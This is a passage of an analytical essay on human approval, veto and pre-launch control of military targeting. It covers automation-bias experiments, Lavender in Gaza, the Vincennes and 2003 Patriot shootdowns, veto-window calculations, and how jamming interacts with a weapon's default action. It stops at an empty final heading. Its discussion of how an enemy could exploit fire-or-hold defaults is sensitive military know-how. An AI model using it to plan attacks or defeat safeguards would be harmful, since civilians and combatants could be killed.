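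They changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. People who got every practice round wrong switched over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But switching is an imperfect measure of overconfidence, because it includes people who rightly dropped a wrong answer for correct advice.

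Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and separated switches to correct advice from switches to wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. The totals behind these percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. A statistical model limited to trials with wrong advice predicts rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

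They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but calling this a serious failing in the opposite direction would be an overstatement.

With five easier rounds for each of 236 cadets and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 trials with advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of them, even those in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

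The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, and it survives an adjustment for practice scores, on which they did much better (77% correct against 52%, which is close to guessing). Kahn and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether training explains the difference. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, although its advice was no more accurate in that condition. This weakens the paper's view that cadets trust machines in the right measure, because they were responding to a label that any weapon in the field will also carry.

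The order of events matters most for approval in war. Everyone in these experiments committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the operator in the command post sees the label "launcher" first. Neither experiment compared its more favourable arrangement with the usual one. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly accurate, so a reliable system might make its operators more complacent than these advisers did.

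### USS Vincennes

People can also make mistakes by overruling a machine. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own judgement.

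The captain approved the attack, so the engagement met the definition of human-in-the-loop control. The failure came earlier, in orientation, when crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them while the ship's own recordings showed it climbing. Firing was a reasonable response to an enemy fighter diving at the ship, but the approval step did not check whether there was one. One case cannot show how often crews make this mistake, but it shows that having correct information on board is not enough if nobody has the job of comparing it with what the crew believes.

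### Lavender

The most disputed case of approval concerns Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a 2026 interview about their research, Woodcock and Rehak explain that Lavender scores each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 for likely links to militant groups, and that users can set the score above which people become targets. According to the officers, as summarised in *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war.

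One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, checking dozens a day, and adding no value "apart from being a stamp of approval". According to an extract in Longreads (2024), the purpose of the check was to make sure that the target was male. Such a check can catch a woman whom the software flagged by mistake, but not a male civilian. Sources also described an internal assessment that found about one identification in ten was wrong. Across the whole list, that would be some 3,700 people, although being on the list did not necessarily lead to an attack.

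The Israeli military rejects this description. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of operatives whom it may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. The IDF repeated its position in 2026 in response to *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham co-directed. Fabian reports in *'Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous'* that the military said AI had never independently selected targets, that operational commanders decide on strikes, and that the film's witnesses mostly knew only the early stages of the process. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), the film-makers answer that some of their sources took part in final authorisations.

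Both sides agree that people approved the strikes. The military mainly cites its rules, while the officers describe what they did, and an army can have strict rules but lax practice. The 20 seconds may also have covered only one of several stages. Slashdot, quoting the Washington Post, describes a chain in which an analyst vets a recommendation, a senior officer adds it to a bank of targets and an officer signs off. The later stages would help only if those officers reviewed the evidence themselves. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders can't fully test the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

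Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the rules of engagement, meaning the level of confidence that commanders accepted. The officer's figures lend this some support. Checking fifty targets at 20 seconds each takes 17 minutes, which leaves most of a shift for longer checks unless other duties filled it. In Abraham's account, the army also did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or the basis for the machine's output. If that is right, the checks were brief more because of the standard commanders had set, which they could have raised, than because officers were overloaded.

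### What would make approval substantive

The officer who refused 80% of the mistaken requests had a second source of information, which is the best supported of the proposed remedies. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation bias in which the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations from the machine did less well, and simplistic or mentally demanding ones could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

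A strike in Iran shows how checking a target against an independent source might catch an error. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* reports that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that an American cruise missile had probably hit a school in Minab, killing over 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The reported cause was outdated coordinates from a military intelligence agency. Public satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. An officer who checked the target against the same agency's files would have found nothing wrong, but one who checked a recent photograph might have stopped the attack. These findings do not establish whether Maven proposed the target, but a check against the agency's files would have had the same weakness if a person had proposed it.

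The evidence on the effect of time is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds had less time and more hidden features, and they always came last, so any of these could have caused the extra switching. Comparing seven seconds with ten is also a poor basis for predicting how 20 minutes would differ from 20 seconds. More time should help an operator who has another source to consult, but it will do little for one who can only keep looking at the same picture.

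Neither experiment tested the authority to refuse, because participants could ignore the advice without penalty. Officers may be under pressure from their superiors. Ben Daniel repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the Gaza war, at which the chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. According to an investigation summarised in *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted*, an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers authorise attacks that risked up to 20 civilian deaths. The military says that such figures only determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that the officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. Even on that reading, the order let more officers approve attacks but gave them no added protection if they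 refused. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that procedures requiring more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants will produce bad results even if no individual is biased.

Field results do not show that human approval with software support has made strikes safer. The Israeli military told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of the software in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the software had reduced it. Neither claim isolates the effect of the approval step, because the number and type of targets can change along with the software.

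Recorded reasons would make that effect easier to study. Feldman and colleagues want weapon systems to record how inputs led to recommendations and actions, because they expect that people will be able to analyse most machine-speed engagements only afterwards. A log of how long officers spent on each Lavender target, what they consulted and how many they refused would settle much of the argument about the 20 seconds. There is no evidence here that writing down a reason makes officers more careful at the time, and under pressure they could treat it as a formality. Records of refusals could also supply training data. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) cites a review of the 2021 fighting in Gaza, when Israel first tried the Gospel, a system that suggests targets. According to the review, the software had plenty of training data on what counted as a target but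 lacked data on what analysts had examined and rejected.

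## Human on the loop: attack unless someone stops it

The American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, can work with a human in the loop or on it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) compares the two modes in a table of Boyd's four steps, where they differ only at "decide". The battery needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and has come to doubt that people can supervise the automatic mode reliably.

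### One engagement under supervision

Suppose the same missile battery guarding an airfield is now set to fire by itself. Its radar picks up an object 15 km away, flying towards the runway at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. The software spends five seconds measuring the object's path and comparing it with stored profiles, and finds a match with a cruise missile. By then the object is 13.5 km away. An alarm sounds, and the supervisor's screen shows a symbol, a label and a countdown.

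The designers can let the battery launch as soon as it finds a match or make it wait until the last useful moment, which in this example comes when the object is 3 km out. During the wait the radar keeps measuring, and the software may change its classification. Launching immediately leaves time for a second interceptor if the first one misses, but the supervisor can then only try to abort an interceptor already in flight. Patriot allows this, but a shell fired from a gun can't be recalled.

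The battery fires if the supervisor does nothing, whether they agree with the attack, are confused, or are looking at another screen. Investigators therefore can't tell from the lack of a veto whether anybody looked. If the attack had required approval, they would at least know that somebody had pressed a button.

### The veto window

The veto window is the time between the moment the supervisor learns of an intended attack and the last moment at which anyone can stop it. Let *D* be the distance at which the radar first tracks the object, *d* the distance by which the battery must fire, *v* the object's speed and *c* the time the machine needs for classification. If the battery waits as long as it can, the window is

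*W* = (*D* − *d*) / *v* − *c*,

and the supervisor can stop a mistaken launch only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to transmit < *W*.

Here the object has 12 km to cover. At 300 m/s that takes 40 seconds, and at 900 m/s about 13. Classification takes five seconds, which leaves windows of 35 and about 8 seconds.

The operator's time is harder to estimate. ARI, a US policy group, reviewed some of the research in an April 2026 paper on autonomous weapons. It concluded that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving noticeably until about seven. If the operator takes seven seconds to understand the situation, plus invented figures of two seconds to notice, two to choose and one to transmit, the total is 12 seconds.

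| Speed of the object | Time from 15 km to 3 km | Veto window | Margin after 12 seconds of operator time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 40 s | 35 s | 23 s to spare |
| 600 m/s | 20 s | 15 s | 3 s to spare |
| 900 m/s | 13.3 s | 8.3 s | 3.7 s too late |

The supervisor can no longer intervene in time once the missile is faster than about 700 m/s. If they spend three seconds understanding the situation instead of seven, the total falls to eight seconds, which is just fast enough for the 900 m/s missile, but they must act with minimal understanding of what it is. Even seven seconds may be too short, because ARI's figures come partly from a study of drivers in automated cars, who had to understand a familiar kind of road scene. Working out whose aircraft a symbol represents is a different task and probably takes longer.

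A longer-ranged radar would help. If the target approaches at 900 m/s, the supervisor gets the full 12 seconds when tracking begins at 18.3 km. Faster software that cuts classification from five seconds to one also lengthens the window, to 12.3 seconds, provided the designers don't use the time saved to launch earlier.

A supervisor can run out of time when several missiles arrive at once. Slow missiles travelling at 300 m/s leave a window of 35 seconds, which is comfortably enough to check one, but checking three one after another takes 36 seconds.

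ARI wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, and calls this a minimum rather than an ideal. The example of the 900 m/s missile would meet this minimum because the supervisor has more than eight seconds, even though they need 12. The rule might not apply in that case anyway, because ARI would exempt time-critical defences and let commanders seek waivers. The exemption is understandable, but it covers the weapons that most often operate under this kind of supervision.

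### The default action

A weapon is hard to supervise when the window for stopping it is short, but it can also be hard to supervise with hours to spare if it produces more work than its supervisor can handle. The munitions in the first valley flagged 64 objects at the loose threshold, 45 correctly and 19 wrongly. Suppose one reviewer has time to examine half of these flags and catches 80% of the errors in that half.

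The reviewer sees about 22 correct flags and 9 or 10 wrong ones, stops 7 or 8 of the wrong ones and lets about 2 through. These results are the same whether the weapon needs approval or may attack unless vetoed. Nobody examines the other 32 flags, so the weapon attacks those targets only if it doesn't need approval.

| Arrangement | Flagged lawful targets attacked | Flagged lawful targets missed | Wrong attacks |
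|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | about half of 45 | about half of 45 | about 2 |
| Veto | 45 | 0 | about 11 |
| Approval, radio link down | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Veto, radio link down | 45 | 0 | 19 |
| Veto with a rule to hold fire, radio link down | 0 | 45 | 0 |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the reviewed half has the same mix as the rest, that the reviewer never rejects a correct flag, that requests for approval eventually lapse, and that the reviewer performs equally well under both arrangements.

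If the reviewer had time for all 64 flags, approval and veto would both lead to 45 correct attacks and about 4 wrong ones. The default action therefore matters mainly when there are too few reviewers to check every flag.

Which default is better depends on the proportion of lawful targets among the flags that nobody gets to review. In the first valley, switching from approval to veto adds one wrong attack for every 2.4 extra launchers destroyed. A commander might accept that if the launchers are about to fire on a town. In the second valley, where only 5 of the 1,000 objects are lawful targets, the same switch adds more than four wrong attacks for each extra launcher destroyed. That leaves little case for a veto, even though the software and the reviewer are no worse than in the first valley.

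The assumption that the supervisor and the approving officer spot errors equally well probably makes the veto look better than it is. If a supervisor who only watches catches 40% of the errors instead of 80%, wrong attacks rise from about 11 to about 15. Delay also does more harm under a veto. An officer who must approve attacks can return to a doubtful request later, if the target is still there, but a supervisor who recognises a bus one second too late can't stop the attack.

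Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, call human-in-the-loop control "management by consent" and human-on-the-loop control "management by exception". They favour consent because it forces operators to stay engaged, and would reserve exception for situations with almost no time to respond. They also want the software to warn people while it is still compensating for a problem, because automation that masks problems can fail suddenly and leave the supervisor to take over with no understanding of the problem.

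### When the link fails

In the last three rows of the table, the radio link fails before the munitions find anything. ARI calls lost communications the best operational argument for autonomy, because a jammed weapon is useless without it. It adds that nobody can call back a mistaken attack once the link is lost.

An enemy can exploit either default by jamming communications. Jamming stops a weapon that needs approval from attacking. If the weapon attacks unless vetoed, jamming keeps the supervisor from intervening, which an enemy might want if it has set out decoys or parked its launchers among civilian lorries. Requiring the weapon to hold fire when it loses contact would again let the enemy block attacks by jamming. No setting prevents both problems, so someone has to decide in advance whether an unsupervised attack or a missed one would be worse.

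Even a ten-second dropout can cover the whole eight-second window in which a supervisor might have stopped the launch against the 900 m/s missile. If the launch needed human approval instead, the same dropout would delay that approval by ten seconds. A rule to hold fire when the link is lost helps only if the weapon detects the loss quickly. A weapon that checks for a signal every 20 seconds can lose the link and attack before the next check.

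On a ship or at a missile battery, the supervisor usually sits close to the weapon and controls it by cable, so losing the command link is less of a worry. The links that bring in information from elsewhere can still fail. If they do, the supervisor can still stop an attack but has less information for deciding whether to.

### Phalanx and other close defences

ARI lists the Phalanx gun, Patriot and Aegis among weapons that for decades have been able to attack under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot. Older systems of this kind follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace why one fired. White treats Phalanx, Aegis and Israel's Iron Dome as the extreme case of "predict-act", because their software calculates where a fast-moving threat will be and fires automatically.

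A gun of this type works at short range, so the supervisor has only a short window in which to stop it. Suppose it first tracks a target at 5 km, must open fire by 2 km, and needs one second to classify the target. A missile at 300 m/s then leaves a window of nine seconds, less than the 12 the supervisor needs, while an aircraft at 100 m/s leaves 29 seconds. The sailor watching the gun is therefore on the loop for the aircraft but, in effect, out of the loop for the missile, even though the gun's setting is the same. This may explain much of the disagreement over how to classify Phalanx.

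Navies have good reasons to accept such a short window. A ship that waits too long gets hit, and few friendly objects fly straight at it at missile speed. Johnson (2022) is sceptical of automating military decisions in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, but he grants that automation generally helps where the information is good and the judgement fairly predictable. Close defence at sea often meets both conditions, unlike air defence over Iraq in 2003.

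### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been an enemy warhead, and in a nuclear war the United States would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft. When it was introduced in 1984, the US Army's guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles left crews too little time to run each engagement themselves. According to Hawley, apparent success against the Scuds made the Army complacent, and it then reduced its crews' experience and training.

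On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the official inquiry. The Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for identification, got no reply, and launched. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command similarly concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules.

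Most of the causes the inquiry found were in the observation and orientation stages. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent fit them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircrew had no warning of it. The battery could query one type of identification signal but had not loaded the codes for another that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace around it.

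The crew's training was a bigger problem than a lack of time. It had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, when they needed to look for longer. The Ministry of Defence says that they had about a minute to decide, five times as long as the supervisor in the example needs. ARI puts it at under ten seconds and uses the case to argue that short timelines make supervision meaningless, but the British inquiry is the better authority because it had the witness statements. The inquiry also found that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

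The crew acted on the machine's label, but it is unclear whether this was a failure of human-on-the-loop control. The British account says that the crew launched the missile, which sounds like approval of the attack, while Hawley treats the case as one of misplaced trust in near-autonomous operation.

The second shootdown is the clearer case of a default action going wrong. After the loss of the Tornado, some units left their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing would fire until someone had taken a second look. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that the crews should prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and only the standby setting had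 kept them from firing. The first available launcher fired at the nonexistent missile. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

The standby arrangement was an improvised form of approval. The default action depended on two settings in two places, and the tactical director either did not know about one of them or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the recommendation relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that the pilot's father, a combat pilot in Vietnam, did not hold the operators responsible either.

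The overall figures resemble those of the second valley. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or over 4,000 flights for every missile. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and the panel judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights, but American batteries carried out just 11 engagements, so 2 of the 11, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

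The panel called the missile defence a substantial success. It also concluded that a largely automatic protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to the conditions there, and it asked for more operator control. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes the fuller recommendation, to move Patriot towards a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy. However, human control does not always prevent friendly fire. In a third incident that the panel examined, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

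The changes that followed required humans to approve Patriot's engagements rather than veto them. The US Air Force, which controlled those engagements, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the effect of the new default was not tested. The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). It is a single dedicated setting that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, as the standby arrangement was meant to do.

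### Why watching is harder than it looks

A year after the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, drawing on Patriot and on research on automation, argues that they mostly can't. People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and they start to skip checks when nothing goes wrong for a long time. Because crews no longer run engagements themselves, they also lose their sense of what is normal, so they are slower to notice a fault and to take over when they do.

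Long periods of watching increase the time a supervisor needs to notice and understand a problem. The 12 seconds in the example apply to a supervisor who is alert and up to date. A supervisor who has watched a quiet screen for hours may need much longer, but the window for stopping the attack stays the same.

Supervisors therefore need more training than operators did, because they have to know what the software does and when it goes wrong. The US Army did the opposite after 1991. Its crews practised set drills for routine situations, and Hawley compares the result to brittle software, which handles familiar situations but fails in unfamiliar ones. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official setting.

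In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned the Army about its use of the automatic mode, so he has reason to feel vindicated. Two shootdowns are a small sample, but he also reports that similar misclassifications appeared in tests before 2003 and that similar incidents still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. He accepts that the Army has improved its procedures and now teaches crews to question the system's classifications, but he thinks that training is still too short and that soldiers move on before they become proficient.

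### The case for supervision at machine speed

Hawley nevertheless favours highly automated defence in some circumstances, such as when many ballistic missiles arrive together, because people trying to approve each shot could be overwhelmed. He also warns about supervisors who trust the machine too little and intervene so often that it can't do its job. If the earlier example had 30 missiles instead of three, a crew that insisted on checking each one would lose most of what it was protecting.

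A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, generalises the argument. It argues that software can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but the whole cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. An adversary who removes that person will be faster by orders of magnitude. The article starts with computer security, where it says the average time between the disclosure of a weakness and the first attack using it fell from a year in about 2021 to a day in 2026. If a person must review every repair, the review may delay it until after the attack. Michael Raska, a defence scholar at RSIS in Singapore, made a similar case in a January 2025 commentary for the institute. He expects machines to follow preset rules for tasks such as intercepting hypersonic missiles, because people could not respond in time.

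The Cipher Brief's article also criticizes supervision that exists only on paper. If a reviewer can't really check the machine's output, the review adds delay without adding safety. The article recommends either slowing the system or narrowing its task so that the reviewer can check the output, or admitting that the machine is acting alone and designing the safeguards accordingly. This criticism fits the timing condition, because a supervisor who needs 12 seconds but has only eight is no safeguard against a mistaken launch.

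The argument is strongest when the incoming weapon sets the deadline, as when a missile is 3 km from an airfield. Delay is also risky with the launchers in the valley, because they may move or fire, but much of the hurry comes from how many targets a commander wants to attack by evening and how few people are there to review them. ARI quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who thinks that for many weapons a person could still authorise each target without losing much time. Evidence that ships need automatic guns is therefore weak evidence that munitions hunting for vehicles need to attack automatically. The comparison with computer security has a similar limit, which the article acknowledges, because a bad repair to an isolated computer can usually be undone.

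### What speed leaves out

Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, objects that a faster decision is not necessarily a better one. A force should act when doing so gives it the greatest advantage over the adversary, and it can run through its own cycle so quickly that it loses touch with what the other side is doing. In the Tornado case, a slower crew would have had more measurements, the software would probably have corrected itself, and the missile would not have launched. Acting early had no benefit that night because there was nothing to defend against.

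Boyd's argument for tempo also has to be applied carefully here, because it relied on confusing a slower adversary, and a missile in flight can't panic. Defenders need to stop the missile before it hits. Once they can do that reliably, extra speed is useful mainly because it gives them time for a second look or a second shot.

Johnson says that people who cite the OODA loop as a recipe for speed leave out orientation, its most important part. He argues that machine learning can't provide orientation in war, where data are scarce, enemies deceive, and situations rarely repeat. He also cites Boyd's warning that the fast rhythm of lower levels has to fit within the slower rhythm of higher ones. A battery that fires in seconds can commit a government to a course of action before it has had the hours it needs to decide what it wants.

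Johnson is mainly concerned with command and strategy, and his claim that machines can't orient reliably is too broad for a gun that only has to recognise incoming missiles. People can do most of the orienting for such a gun beforehand, but they have to do it well. The crew that shot down the Tornado had criteria that weren't tailored to any particular war, and they lacked a proper picture of the local airspace. Speeding up the rest of the cycle would have led them to make the same mistake sooner.

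Three months after his optimistic commentary, Raska (2025) put more weight on the dangers in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*. He describes a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems interpret the same events with varying reliability and people can't check the sources or the logic in time. An enemy can then cause confusion at machine speed by feeding these systems false data. Boyd wanted to cause this kind of confusion in an opponent's orientation, and a force that automates its own orientation may make that easier for its opponent.

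Limited evidence suggests that speed makes crises more dangerous. Daniels cites a 2020 wargame by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in which machine decision-making led to quicker escalation and the machines were worse than people at responding to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. A wargame can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. White draws on the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when competing trading programs wiped out roughly a trillion dollars in minutes. He fears a military equivalent in which a sensor error triggers one side's automatic response, which triggers the other's, before any leader knows that a crisis has begun. The comparison is imperfect, and White's scenario is worse, because exchanges can halt trading for everyone but no one has that authority over two opposing armed forces.

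His remedy is to make restraint, such as a defensive posture or silent standby, the automatic response when a system is uncertain. This makes good sense for two nuclear powers in a tense standoff, where waiting usually does little harm and a mistaken attack could start a nuclear war. It is much less attractive to a ship's crew with a missile nine seconds away, because standby may mean being hit. White allows for this by setting a lower confidence threshold for fast defensive fighting. The choice is hardest for a ship in the middle of such a standoff, whose crew may have nine seconds to defend themselves and could start the war by mistake.

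## Human control exercised before the weapon is launched

A ship's crew can't do much thinking in nine seconds, so they have to do most of it earlier. If no one can intervene after launch, people have to do all of it before then.

### The loops around an engagement

Each engagement runs inside the slower decision cycles of a mission and a campaign, which set limits for it. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes how this works in NATO, drawing on military documents and on conversations with more than fifty practitioners. NATO's staged narrowing of targets is part of a six-phase cycle, which starts once the alliance's governing council has set its political objectives:

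1. The commander turns the objectives into military tasks.
2. Staff officers study the enemy's systems, then check, nominate and rank particular targets.
3. They match each target with a weapon or a non-lethal method, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
5. The units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess the results, which feed into the next round of phase 1.

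The whole targeting cycle described earlier, from finding a target to assessing the attack, happens within phase 5. It may take minutes, whereas studying a complicated target in phase 2 can take months. At an oil refinery, for example, planners need to know which part to hit, because hitting the wrong one might start a fire that endangers people living nearby.

Ekelhof argues that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, and that people debating autonomous weapons misjudge this control because they look only at the moment of attack. She reports an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of targeting work. An analyst who put a building on the target list may have had more influence over its destruction than the pilot who bombed it months later. She also cites research on American drone strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties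 depended on the entire process, including planning and training, and not just on the aircraft.

This is convincing for attacks on listed targets, but less so for a weapon that searches an area, because staff can't check an object in phases 2 and 3 before anyone has found it. Ekelhof leaves out weapons used in self-defence for a similar reason, since their crews skip most of the process. She also warns that each decision in the chain limits the later ones, and that new technology could shift responsibility along the chain until nobody clearly holds it.

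### Sending a weapon to hunt radars

Planners can settle some decisions before launching the Harpy, an Israeli munition that searches for radar emissions and dives on a match. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it "fully autonomous" in the brochure *HARPY NG* (2025) and advertises elsewhere that operators can launch it without knowing where the target is. Operators can also launch several at once to cover an area, according to Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV*.

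Suppose an air force wants its aircraft to cross an enemy coast at 04:30. Its staff finish their last survey of the area behind the coast at midnight. A Harpy-type munition takes off at 02:00, arrives at 03:00 and searches until 05:00. Nobody can contact it after take-off.

| Control | Invented setting | What it limits | What planners can't foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Protect the aircraft during the crossing | Excludes attacks that have no bearing on the crossing | The aircraft turn back, so the attack no longer has a purpose |
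| Target type | Signals of three enemy air-defence radars | Excludes buildings, vehicles and radars with other signals | A friendly unit has captured one of these radars and is using it |
| Area | A square of 20 by 20 km | Keeps the munition away from a town to the south | People from the town flee into the square |
| Duration | Two hours of searching | Ends the danger at 05:00 | A ceasefire begins at 03:30 |
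| Number | One munition | Allows one attack at most | Which of several radars it will hit |
| Rules of engagement | No attacks near the hospital on the map | Protects a site that planners know about | Doctors open a clinic somewhere else |
| Conditions for aborting | Break off if the radar stops transmitting | Spares a radar that the enemy has switched off | A bus stops beside a radar that is still transmitting |

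Restricting the target type is an unusually strong control here because a radar's signal helps to identify it as a military object, but the signal contains no information about who is near the radar.

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) proposes that commanders work through a checklist before launch. It would cover the flight path, the area, the time the weapon may operate without human contact, and the permitted targets in each phase of an operation. He also proposes that the authority to launch depend on the risk. A division or joint task force would decide whether to launch the most controversial weapons, which fly deep into enemy territory, and a brigade or battalion would decide on the others. According to his account of American policy, a weapon that can't finish its task within the set time and area must obtain new guidance, destroy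 itself or return to base.

The human is out of the loop during the engagement itself. Deveraux says that a human is always in the loop because people make all these choices beforehand. This use of the phrase is too broad, because people also choose where to bury landmines, and by that standard every weapon has a human in the loop.

### Wood's case for weapons out of the loop

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, argues that militaries can permissibly use autonomous weapons, and that limits set in advance can give people "meaningful human control" over them. He traces this phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, who used it in 2013 when he called on the British government to regulate them. Most people who use the phrase agree that control requires more than a person pressing a button, but disagree about what else it requires.

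Wood argues that a person who sets a thermostat to 72°F controls the temperature of the room, even though the thermostat turns the heating on and off by itself. For weapons, he uses Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control depends on the policy loop.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. To avoid hitting bulldozers, its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, send it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks are still deployed, or require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood compares the user to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are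 firing. The soldier knows that civilians might be inside, accepts some risk, and remains in control of the grenade.

He also argues that requiring people to control every individual attack as it happens would rule out missile defences that have operated for decades, and perhaps bombs that scatter many warheads over an area. He calls such a requirement a ban in disguise. A critic could exempt missile defences, but would then have to explain why the exemption doesn't extend to a weapon hunting for radars over an empty desert.

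Wood excludes weapons that keep learning in the field from his defence, assumes that users act in good faith, and says that precautions will probably have to increase with the time and distance between launch and impact. He is more worried about some decision support systems. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to think through the attack beforehand, whereas an officer who receives a list of proposed targets may defer to it. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets fits this description. But a planner can defer too, by accepting the standard signal library and the usual search area without thinking about either.

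Wood sometimes means too little by "control". He says that a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over the gun and is using it negligently. If so, a person can commit a crime by firing a weapon that is under meaningful human control, and showing that such control existed doesn't establish that a launch was acceptable. Elsewhere he sets a stricter and better condition, that users must know the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. Whether a planner can meet it depends partly on how much changes between the last check of the area and the attack.

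### How prior control decays

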